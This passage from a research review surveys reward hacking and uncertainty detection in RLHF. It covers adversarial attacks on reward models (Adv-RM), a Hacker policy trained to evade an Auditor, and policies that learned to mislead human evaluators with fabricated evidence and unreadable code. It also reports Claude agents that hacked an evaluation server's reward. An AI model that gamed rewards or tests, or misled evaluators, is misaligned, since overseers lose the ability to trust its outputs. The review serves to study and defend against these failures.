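Responses from the most cautious policy were slightly closer to the centre of the reward models' training data than those from the least cautious one (a cosine distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175), but the reward models disagreed more about the most cautious policy's responses. A distance-based detector and an ensemble would therefore have ranked the two policies in opposite orders. Sahoo and colleagues trained on the plain average score, so their results don't show whether penalising the disagreement would have helped.

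### Retraining as the policy changes

Developers can update a reward model or detector on what the policy has learned to write. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label new responses from the latest policy, trained a new proxy reward model on the labels, and then used the proxy to train a new policy.

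In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive. Combining the labels from all rounds worked best, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every design tested. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had already exploited one reward model often failed to recover when it trained on the next. Outside a simulation, each round would also need new human labels.

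Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for the errors before the policy finds them, and they do so without human labels. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to write responses on which two reward models disagree. It maximises

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y),$$

where $r_1$ is the reward model under attack and $r_2$ a second one, on the condition that $r_1$ scores the response above the average for that prompt. Adv-RM then adds about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each labelled as worse than an ordinary response, and trains a new reward model from scratch.

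The attacks worked well on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. In 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively, human judges preferred the ordinary response even though the reward model scored the attack's response higher. Training a policy on the reward model for too long produced such errors in only 18% to 24% of cases. Some of the successful attack responses just repeated the prompt, and others had no punctuation.

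A policy trained with Adv-RM kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. In a test with a gold reward model, though, its peak quality was only slightly higher, so most of the benefit was that quality declined more slowly. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, probably because the examples resemble one another. After two rounds, which took about three times as much computation as standard training, the attack no longer succeeded, but that shows only that this kind of search could find no more errors.

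Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement had a correlation with gold quality of −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial ones. They conclude that penalising disagreement throughout training mostly adds noise, and that using it to find bad examples is better. The stronger correlation is partly a product of the search, which looked for responses that the second reward model scored very low.

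Adv-RM misses errors that both reward models make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Its objective also steers the search away from these errors, because it subtracts $\lambda$ times the second model's score from the first model's score. With $\lambda = 10$, a typical value in their experiments, a response that both models wrongly score at 3 gets $3 - 30 = -27$, while a response that they score at 1 and −2 gets $1 + 20 = 21$.

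The automatic labels can also make the reward model too cautious. If the first model is right about an unusual response and the second is wrong, Adv-RM labels a good response as bad. In 17% and 21% of cases for the two larger models attacked, people did not find the adversarial response worse.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) retrain the detector instead. They alternate between training two models. The Hacker is a policy trained to get high scores from a frozen reward model without being caught. The Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's activations to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. They then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward $r A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets how severe the penalty is.

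The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting the tests instead of solving the programming problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
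| Added KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of an ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. The Hacker can find an exploit without any disagreement between reward models, and retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses reduced both kinds of hacking more than Adv-RM did. Using the Auditor during training reduced them further.

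The Auditor's AUROC averaged 82%. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on one kind of exploit and tested it on another, its AUROC was 75% to 77% between sycophancy and excessive length, but only 55% to 62% when either kind was code gaming. They also report that it missed 5% to 9% of exploits and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine responses. Those error rates imply an AUROC of at least 85%, so they must come from an easier set of responses than the 82% did. The lower rates of sycophancy and gaming are better evidence than the AUROC or the error rates, because they were measured in policies trained against the Auditor.

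Ordinary training on $rA^\gamma$ rewards a policy for fooling the Auditor much as the Hacker's own reward did, because for a positive score, raising $rA^\gamma$ is the same as raising $\log r + \gamma \log A$. Beigi and colleagues expect the frozen Auditor to stay reliable because ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did, but given this similarity, that isn't obvious. A longer training run could still find exploits that the Hacker did not find.

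The Auditor also penalises good responses. Genuine responses kept about 80% of their reward, compared with 5% to 7% for exploits, but the penalty changed their order, and higher values of $\gamma$ began to suppress them. The way Beigi and colleagues choose training examples makes this likely. Their genuine examples are responses that people preferred in the original data, and their exploits are responses from the Hacker that score higher than those and differ from the rejected response in an unusual direction. A new kind of response that is better than anything the raters saw would fit the description of an exploit.

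## How can reward-model uncertainty be tested against answers the raters did not know?

Tests that count the human choice as correct, as *RewardUQ* does, can't show whether a reward model was uncertain about the mistakes it learned from its raters. Testing that requires a second, more accurate set of labels, hidden from both the raters and the reward model.

### Two labels for every comparison

The experimenters choose questions on which their raters are limited in a known way and for which a better answer exists. They train the reward model only on the raters' labels. For each new comparison, they record the raters' choice, the better answer (the key), the model's choice and uncertainty, and whether the comparison resembles the training data. They can then compute three AUROCs from the same uncertainty scores, each counting different comparisons as positives: those unlike the training data,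 those where the model's choice differs from the raters', and those where it differs from the key.

When there are only two responses to choose from, the model's verdict can be wrong in two ways. The model can make the same mistake as the raters, which is a copied error, or it can disagree with raters who were right. If the raters were wrong and the model disagrees with them, its verdict must be right.

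In an invented example, raters err on 200 of 1,000 test comparisons, and the reward model copies 160 of those errors. It also errs on 60 comparisons that the raters got right. The experimenters flag the model's 100 most uncertain verdicts.

| Raters | Reward model | Comparisons | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 740 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong (copied error) | 160 | 16 |
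| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 |

The flags catch 60 of the 100 disagreements with the raters, six times as many as 100 random flags would catch on average. But they catch only 16 of the 160 copied errors, the same as random flags would. The 900 unflagged verdicts are 95.6% accurate by the raters' labels but only 81.3% accurate by the key. Sending the flagged cases back to the same raters would correct 36 mistakes and introduce 24, but all 60 changes would look like corrections by the raters' labels.

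A single AUROC against the key would hide much of the difference between the model's own errors and those it copied from the raters. The flags catch 52 of all 220 errors, more than twice what chance would give, because they are good at finding the model's own errors. Copied errors therefore need a separate result. Among the 900 comparisons on which the model and the raters agree, the flags mark 10% of the copied errors and 3% of the correct verdicts, so the uncertainty carries some information about copied errors. But most of the comparisons with the highest uncertainty are ones on which the model and the raters disagree.

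The test needs many rater errors to be conclusive. Random flagging would catch between about 9 and 23 of the 160 copied errors in 95% of such tests, so a detector that caught 20 could not be distinguished from chance. The test also needs familiar comparisons that raters get wrong and unfamiliar ones that they get right. If raters erred only on unusual material, a detector that measured only novelty would flag their errors and appear to detect wrong answers.

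### Where a better key comes from

Answer keys are easiest to get in mathematics and code, where a program can check a final number or run a set of tests. Experimenters can collect thousands of these labels and choose raters who couldn't solve the problems themselves. But the labels cover only what the program checks. A correct number can follow from faulty reasoning, tests miss some bugs, and no program can determine which of two correct explanations is kinder or clearer.

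Experts can supply knowledge that the raters lack, as a statistician would for the health summaries. But their answers can't be treated as a perfect judge's, because experts also make mistakes and may share false beliefs with one another. Errors in the key look just like copied errors. If the key were wrong on 2% of the 740 comparisons that both the raters and the model got right, about 15 correct verdicts would count as copied errors.

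Sometimes no single expert can pick the right answer but each can rule one out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates accuracy from such complementary labels. Suppose a question has $K$ options and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A model with accuracy $A$ then picks the ruled-out option with probability

$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = 1-(K-1)\,q.$$

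With four options and $q = 5\%$, accuracy is 85%. These labels identify only a third of the individual errors, but comparing $q$ between flagged and unflagged answers would still show whether uncertainty predicts error.

Giving the same raters more time, or the documents they lacked, produces an answer key that isolates mistakes made in haste or without that information. This kind of key is the weakest substitute for answers to questions beyond people's ability, because it corrects only mistakes the raters could have corrected themselves. For example, a rater who misunderstands statistical significance will probably still misunderstand it after an extra hour.

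Outcomes known later, such as whether a forecast came true, don't depend on anyone's judgement. But they arrive slowly, are noisy (a sound 70% forecast fails three times in ten), and usually exist only for the option somebody chose. *UQ* (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from a pool of over 3 million on Stack Exchange sites. Once someone solves one of them, its answer could be used to test a detector, since no earlier rater could have known it. Until then, the project relies on automated validators and expert reviewers, so it can't measure a detector's errors.

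### Non-experts with a capable assistant

In sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model more capable than they are, and experts check the results only at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with existing answer keys in place of the experts. One group answered exam questions, and another answered questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes for each. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chat model.

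| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People's confidence matters more here than their accuracy. On exam questions, the assistant raised average confidence from 54% to 80%, a larger increase than in accuracy. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions but was right on only 81% of those. A reviewer who checked every less certain answer would have found only about six of its 22 errors, because the other 16 or so came with maximum confidence. On the story questions, about 11 of 14 errors came with maximum confidence.

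Bowman and colleagues measured the calibration of the people, the assistant and the two together, but not the uncertainty of a reward model. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which real raters wouldn't see, and left out one unusually strong participant from each group of five.

Later work has mostly continued to study how well people can supervise a model. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), two studies gave human judges extra help, but the judges did no better overall than people who consulted the model freely. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a separate expert evaluator, who judges the product requirements a model writes for a non-expert user. Neither paper tests a reward model's uncertainty.

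*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) comes closer, because it compares a model's confidence with its accuracy in checking facts. When confidence was high, the model was more accurate than people with any form of assistance tested, but when confidence was low, people were more accurate. This supports deferring uncertain cases to people. However, the comparison doesn't isolate mistakes that a model learned from its raters, and the model may well be confident when it makes them.

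### Weak teachers and strong students

Experimenters can also replace the raters with a small language model, which makes it cheap to produce large numbers of flawed labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a weak teacher on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a stronger student on the teacher's labels and compared it with a copy of the student trained on correct ones, the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

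$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it. An extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

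The students copied some of their teacher's errors. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so some of that agreement must have been on mistakes. For example, if a teacher is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 85%, the student must share at least half of the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, so copying isn't inevitable. But Burns and colleagues analysed copying through agreement rather than uncertainty, so the results don't show whether students were less certain about the errors they copied. The answer key for the reward-modelling task was also itself a set of human preferences.

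Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured the uncertainty of student reward models trained on labels from weaker teacher models. They used small GPT-2 and Pythia models and harmlessness comparisons, and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) against held-out labels. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. As the teacher got larger, the student's ECE first fell and then rose.

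Their theory says that a student who imitates its teacher closely inherits the teacher's calibration. For two options, if $d$ is the average KL divergence between their predictions, the claimed bound is

$$\big|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{teacher}}\big| \le \sqrt{1-e^{-d}}.$$

This bound can't hold in general. Suppose the first response is better in half of all pairs, and the teacher always gives it a 50% chance of being better. The teacher's ECE is 0. A student that always gives the better response 51% has $d \approx 0.0002$, so the bound allows the two ECEs to differ by at most 1.4 percentage points. But the student is always right with only 51% confidence, so its ECE is 49%. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem, though they describe only average calibration. A reward model that is 80% confident on every pair and right on 80% of them has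 an ECE of 0, but its confidence can't show which judgments are wrong.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the teacher's activations, whether each of the teacher's labels was correct. When the network scored the teacher's labels on other datasets, its AUROC was 92% for general knowledge and 83% to 84% for mathematics. For chess, its AUROC was 91% on new puzzles from the same dataset.

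They then trained students only on the labels with the highest trust scores. The table gives accuracy on general-knowledge questions for two students, with 13 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Labels used for training | OLMo 2 13B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.7% | 78.5% |
| Teacher most confident | 75.1% | 78.8% |
| Same, with five worked examples in the prompt | 77.9% | 79.4% |
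| Two teachers agree | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| Highest trust scores | 80.9% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% | 80.6% |

Plain confidence was hardly better than random selection, and agreement between two teachers helped one student and hurt the other. The activations evidently contained information about errors that those signals missed. But the method detects mistakes in the teacher's labels, not in a reward model trained on them. It also needs correct answers to related questions, and it performed worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Human raters have no activations, so a developer would have to use the reward model's own, and these results don't show whether those would reveal an error copied from the raters.

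Other successors report accuracy. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a weak teacher's labels for one preference dataset and tested them on others. One Qwen student, trained with a method designed to improve transfer, was 0.33 points more accurate than its teacher on the training dataset but 2.61 points less accurate on another. This study also measured accuracy against preference labels.

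Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes Claude agents that searched for better ways to train the student. Human researchers had reached a PGR of 23% in seven days, and the agents reached 97% after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production. The agents had access to an evaluation server, and Anthropic acknowledges that they hacked the reward in ways it had not anticipated. An answer key stays hidden only if experimenters rarely use it to choose between methods. Otherwise they select methods that score well on the key through luck or loopholes, much as best-of-N selects for a reward model's errors.

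### From easy problems to hard ones

Easy-to-hard experiments assume that people label easy cases well and can't label hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained an evaluator on the three easiest of five levels of maths problems and used it to reward a policy on harder ones. The policy could outperform others trained on solutions or final answers from all five levels. As with the easy-to-hard pairs in GENIES, the results can be scored against known answers. But the training labels are mostly correct, so the evaluator has few errors to copy. The experiment tests what happens where labels are missing, which is easier than learning from labels that are consistently wrong. Its result also concerns performance rather than uncertainty.

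The definition of "hard" also matters. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) replaces the coarse split into easy and hard with a scale from item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model $j$ solves question $i$ is $\sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$, where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. But the scale uses only models' results, and questions that are hard for models may be easy for people. So a two-label test would need the raters' own error rate at each difficulty level.

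*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a dataset of blogs labeled with each author's gender as an answer key. Language models are far better than people at guessing gender from the text, and prompting them with weak human labels did not bring out their full ability. The study also shows that a key is unfair if the model cannot infer the standard behind it. When the study used an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, its label-free method did no better than chance, because the model had no information about that preference. A reward model's failure to flag errors against such a key would be weak evidence about the detector.

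Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder datasets, some with a feature more noticeable than truth, some with unbalanced training sets, and some with questions that have no well-defined answer. No technique they tested, whether label-free or trained on easy cases, did reliably well on any of these challenges, and ensembles helped only partly. The noticeable feature resembles the crisp claim in the health summaries, which suggests a way to plant rater errors. However, the experiment tests whether the techniques find the truth, not whether a reward model's uncertainty reveals when they haven't.

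### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The raters' error rate can also change once a policy trains on their preferences. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human judgements with an answer key before and after such training, using questions about long passages and programming problems. Three to five people without a time limit had set the correct answers for the passages, and the key for the programs was a set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

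They trained one policy on a reward model built from people's ratings of arguments about these passages, and another on a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena preferences. The programming policy earned reward by passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, but the people whose ratings trained the passage-specific reward model had no time limit.

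| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of passage arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved. With the passage-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than chance, so a majority vote among more evaluators could have made the labels even worse. The policies had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Policies trained directly on correctness misled people far less often.

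Wen and colleagues recorded the evaluators' confidence and found that people accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the policy was trained on the passage task. They also tried a probe on the policies' activations, but it performed close to chance, although a similar probe had an AUROC of 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. They did not measure the reward models' uncertainty, which would be straightforward to add. The measurement should cover responses from before and after training, because a detector that finds clumsy errors may miss the persuasive ones that replace them.

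### Uncertainty and collisions in a simulated robot

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, July 2026) compares uncertainty directly with outcomes, although not for a reward model. In its simulation, a robot had to cross a 10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, a planner used a learned model of the robot's surroundings to predict the results of 50 possible action sequences. It chose the sequence with the lowest score, which combined the remaining distance to the goal with $\lambda$ times a risk signal. Without a risk signal, 26% of runs ended in a collision.

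| Risk signal | AUROC for collisions | Collisions, λ = 1 | Collisions, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the learned model | 60% | 30% | 34% |
| Network trained on past collisions | 97% | 16% | 14% |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The distance signal is almost the definition of a collision, so its AUROC is unsurprising. The network trained on past collisions is the more useful comparison because it had to learn from recorded outcomes which situations were dangerous.

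Penalising uncertainty did not make the robot safer, but the evidence that it made the robot less safe is weaker than Wang suggests. The collision rate rose from 26% to 34%, which is 16 more collisions in 200 runs. If the two sets of runs were independent, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The runs shared starting conditions, which may make the comparison more precise, but the paper gives a significance test only for uncertainty against the trained network.

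The learned model was uncertain where it couldn't predict what would happen next, which often wasn't where the robot would crash. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative (−0.06), because their paths are predictable once the sensors detect them. Similarly, a reward model could be confident about a summary that misleads every rater, because the raters' choice is easy to predict.

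The comparison to language models is only an analogy, since Wang tested none. Wang also limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in its path can cause a sudden failure. Uncertainty penalties work better when the robot can observe everything and its surroundings change smoothly.

Wang recommends checking any risk signal against real outcomes before using it as a penalty, and rejecting it if its AUROC is below 65% or its correlation with the outcome is below 0.3. For a reward model, those outcomes would have to come from an answer key the raters had not seen. If developers used the raters' labels instead, a signal could pass the check and still miss every error the reward model had learned from the raters.

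## Can any method recognise a case that the raters could not judge?

Developers have no outcomes to check a detector against in the cases that worry them most. To recognise that the raters could not judge one of these cases, the detector needs information beyond the raters' choices.

### Two worlds with the same comparisons

Suppose raters have compared a thousand pairs of drug-trial summaries. In each pair, one summary says that the drugs work equally well and the other says that the trial found no significant difference. The raters nearly always prefer the first. In world A, the trials were large enough to rule out any difference that matters, so the first summary is accurate and the raters are right to prefer it. In world B, the trials were too small to rule one out, so the same choices are wrong. If the summaries don't mention trial size, the texts and the choices are identical in both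 worlds.

Let $q$ be the true quality in world A, where raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(q(y_1)-q(y_2))$. In world B, let the true quality be $q-b$, and let the raters overrate each response by $b$. Their choices then depend on $(q-b)+b=q$, so every pair has the same choice probabilities in both worlds, and collecting more comparisons would not distinguish the two worlds.

For any detector, the difference between its alarm rates in the two worlds has a limit:

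$$P_B(\text{alarm}) - P_A(\text{alarm}) \;\le\; \max_E \big|P_B(E)-P_A(E)\big|,$$

where $E$ is any event the detector could observe. If it observes only prompts, responses and choices, the right-hand side is zero, and it raises as many false alarms in A as correct ones in B. The scores of an ensemble cannot reveal a shared error for a similar reason, but this argument covers every method that uses nothing beyond the comparisons.

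*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if infinite, exhaustive data from it would be enough to recover a reward function equivalent to the true one. A model that allows any bias $b$ fails this test. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes the same point about users of AI systems, since a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) covers raters who see only part of what happened, where the ambiguity also arises. If a policy hides a failed step, the raters see the same thing as when no step failed.

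Preferring the simpler explanation of a rater's choices doesn't help much. A rater who tends to pick the better response under $q$ makes the same choices as one who tends to pick the worse response under $-q$, and the two descriptions are about equally long. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about irrational agents in general.

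Something close to world B happened in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Common tools for finding wrong labels train a model on the labels and flag those to which it assigns low probability, which works if errors are rare. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that the errors were frequent and mostly went in the same direction, because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. The model learned the mistaken convention and assigned high probability to the wrong labels, so finding the true error rate took human review.

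The argument assumes that everything the detector observes is equally likely in both worlds, and that the detector has no other reason to think one world likelier. Both assumptions can fail. Suppose a statistician who is right 90% of the time checks one of the summaries, and the detector raises an alarm if she rejects the crisp claim. The alarm rate is then 90% in world B and 10% in world A. A reward model built on a pretrained language model also has information that didn't come from the raters. So the argument rules out detectors that use only the comparisons. Whether any other detector can work depends on whether its extra information varies with the raters' competence.

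### Disagreement between raters

The individual raters' labels contain more information than the majority choice. The Dawid-Skene model, a standard way to use them, estimates the correct labels and each rater's reliability together. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) writes it as

$$P(Y,Z,W)=\prod_i p(y_i)\,\prod_j p(w_j)\,\prod_{i,j} p(z_{ij}\mid y_i,w_j),$$

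where $y_i$ is the correct label for item $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave it, and $w_j$ is the rater's reliability, usually a table of how often the rater gives each label for each correct one. The last product covers only the items each rater labelled. Fitting alternates between two steps: find the most probable labels given the reliabilities, then the most probable reliabilities given the labels.

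Suppose rater 1 is 95% accurate, raters 2 and 3 are 60% accurate, and both responses are equally likely to be better beforehand. Rater 1 picks the first response and the others pick the second. The first response then gets a weight of $0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.152$ and the second $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$, so the probability that the first is better is 89%. The model therefore ranks the first response higher, although a simple majority vote would choose the second.

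However, the model badly underestimates the chance of shared errors. If five raters are 95% accurate on ordinary summaries and all prefer the crisp claim, the model puts the odds that they are all wrong at 1 to $19^5$, or about 1 in 2.5 million. That number assumes that the raters err independently once the correct label is fixed, which is false if they share a misconception. Giving each rater a separate reliability for summaries of this kind doesn't help, because unanimous choices fit 100% accuracy with the crisp claim correct exactly as well as 0% accuracy with the crisp claim wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a plausible and testable risk that shared working conditions could also shift many raters' choices together.

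Even when raters disagree, their disagreement is only a modest sign of error. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions in eight datasets, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. At least three people answered each question under each condition. Agreement among the raters separated correct from wrong committee answers with an AUROC of 64%.

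A rater can also disagree with their own earlier judgement. In an example from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a rater gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, but a rating of 6 to a more graphic version. Confusion about the scale could explain some such cases, according to the paper. Inconsistency can reveal that a rater has no settled view, but it can't reveal a firm misconception, because the rater will repeat it.

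Experimenters can learn more by changing what raters see and checking whether their answers change as they should. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) paired outputs with the wrong inputs. Raters correctly marked more outputs as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors, even though whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the request it answers. This exposed a fault common to many raters without an answer key for any item. However, the method only detects faults that make raters' answers inconsistent, so it would miss a rater who always takes "no significant difference" to mean "equally good".

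### Response time and expertise

Two raters may make the same choice, one at once and the other after a long hesitation. In the drift-diffusion model that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, evidence accumulates as

$$S(\tau) = v\tau + B(\tau),$$

where $v$ is the gap between the rater's own values for the two responses, $\tau$ is time and $B$ is random noise (Brownian motion). The rater chooses when $S$ reaches $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. The probability of choosing the response that the rater values more is $\sigma(v)$, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the average time is

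$$\mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}.$$

| Value gap $v$ | Chance of choosing the higher-valued response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.121 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |

Gaps of 4 and 6 produce almost the same choices, but the average time is almost a third shorter at 6. Because the noise averages out, dividing the average end point by the average time gives $v$. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this idea in a training loss designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned reward.

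But $v$ is the gap in the rater's opinion, so response time measures how strongly a rater holds a view, whether or not the view is right. Raters who like the crisp claim will choose it quickly. With the summary full of formulas, raters might hesitate for a long time, which would be a useful warning, or they might give up and guess quickly.

A record of each rater's expertise is more promising, because a statistician's choices about drug trials would differ between worlds A and B. A developer could look for subjects on which specialists and other raters choose differently. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* has experts rule out options in their own fields, and predicts that such narrow questions will reduce systematic bias. This requires an expert for every field, though, and experts are not always the best judges. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that models sometimes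 outperformed experts at judging flawed reasoning, particularly on one set of medical questions.

### Learning to predict rater error

Experts can check only a small sample, but a model could learn from their corrections where the raters tend to go wrong. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, tested how predictable human mistakes are in chess, where an algorithm can evaluate each decision. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than the player's skill or the time available did. This is encouraging because a developer can examine the difficulty of a case without knowing much about the rater.

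Mistakes also have patterns that a model can learn. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated examples of faulty reasoning in which each wrong answer had to match the misconception behind it. Models trained on these examples became better at simulating students' wrong answers and at inferring misconceptions from them. A similar model of raters might predict that people without statistical training will misread "no significant difference".

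*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests going further and inverting a model of human behaviour to correct for bias. Suppose raters choose according to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\sigma(\Delta q + b\,\Delta\ell),$$

where $\Delta q$ is the true difference in quality and $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length. If they choose a response with four extra sentences 88% of the time, $\Delta q + 4b = 2$. With $b=0.5$ the two responses are equally good, while with $b=0$ the longer one is much better. The choices can't determine $b$. Developers could estimate it from pairs in which the extra sentences only repeat what came before, because there they know that $\Delta q$ is at most zero. Using that estimate elsewhere assumes that raters overvalue length to the same extent in a technical summary, where extra sentences may look like rigour.

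*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set of expert labels to guide non-experts. An influence function estimates how a training example affects the model's predictions on other examples, so it can find the non-expert labels that make the reward model disagree with the expert. The non-expert can then adjust their labelling strategy to match the expert's. The experiment simulated both labellers. The method works only if the expert's labels cover the kinds of case that the non-expert gets wrong.

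### Judgements with and without help

One can also ask raters for a verdict, show them a critique of the response, and ask again. If 95% of raters prefer the crisp claim at first but only 40% do after a critique explains statistical significance, they probably lacked something they needed to judge it. The size of the change could measure how well raters can judge the case unaided.

Critiques help people find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), some writers produced misleading answers and described the flaw they had planted in each. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% of the time without them. According to the paper, the descriptions were necessary because without them there is no way to tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one. Both would change the raters' minds, so the change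 alone doesn't show which verdict to trust.

In more recent experiments, help mostly moved people towards the model's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave raters a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. A second method, which split each question into subtasks and left the uncertain ones to people, gave no improvement on any of the three deception datasets. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI was being deceptive.

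Shi and colleagues showed raters either three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet or a set of subtasks that Gemini had mostly filled in. They found a decline when the model was wrong.

| Help | Unaided accuracy where the model was wrong | With help | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

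Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 of the 3,957 questions, and on those the committees with help gave about 220 fewer correct answers than the committees without it. A gap between the aided and unaided verdicts on those questions would suggest that unaided raters couldn't judge the case, when in fact the help had misled the aided raters. Each condition also used different raters, and Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned raters at random, so part of the difference may come from who took part.

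Experts are better at resisting bad help, but they don't do it reliably. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. Their agreement separated planted errors from correct ratings with an AUROC of 77%. They caught 55% of four-point errors and 29% of two-point errors. In cases with a planted error, 17% of the experts' revisions were misdirected.

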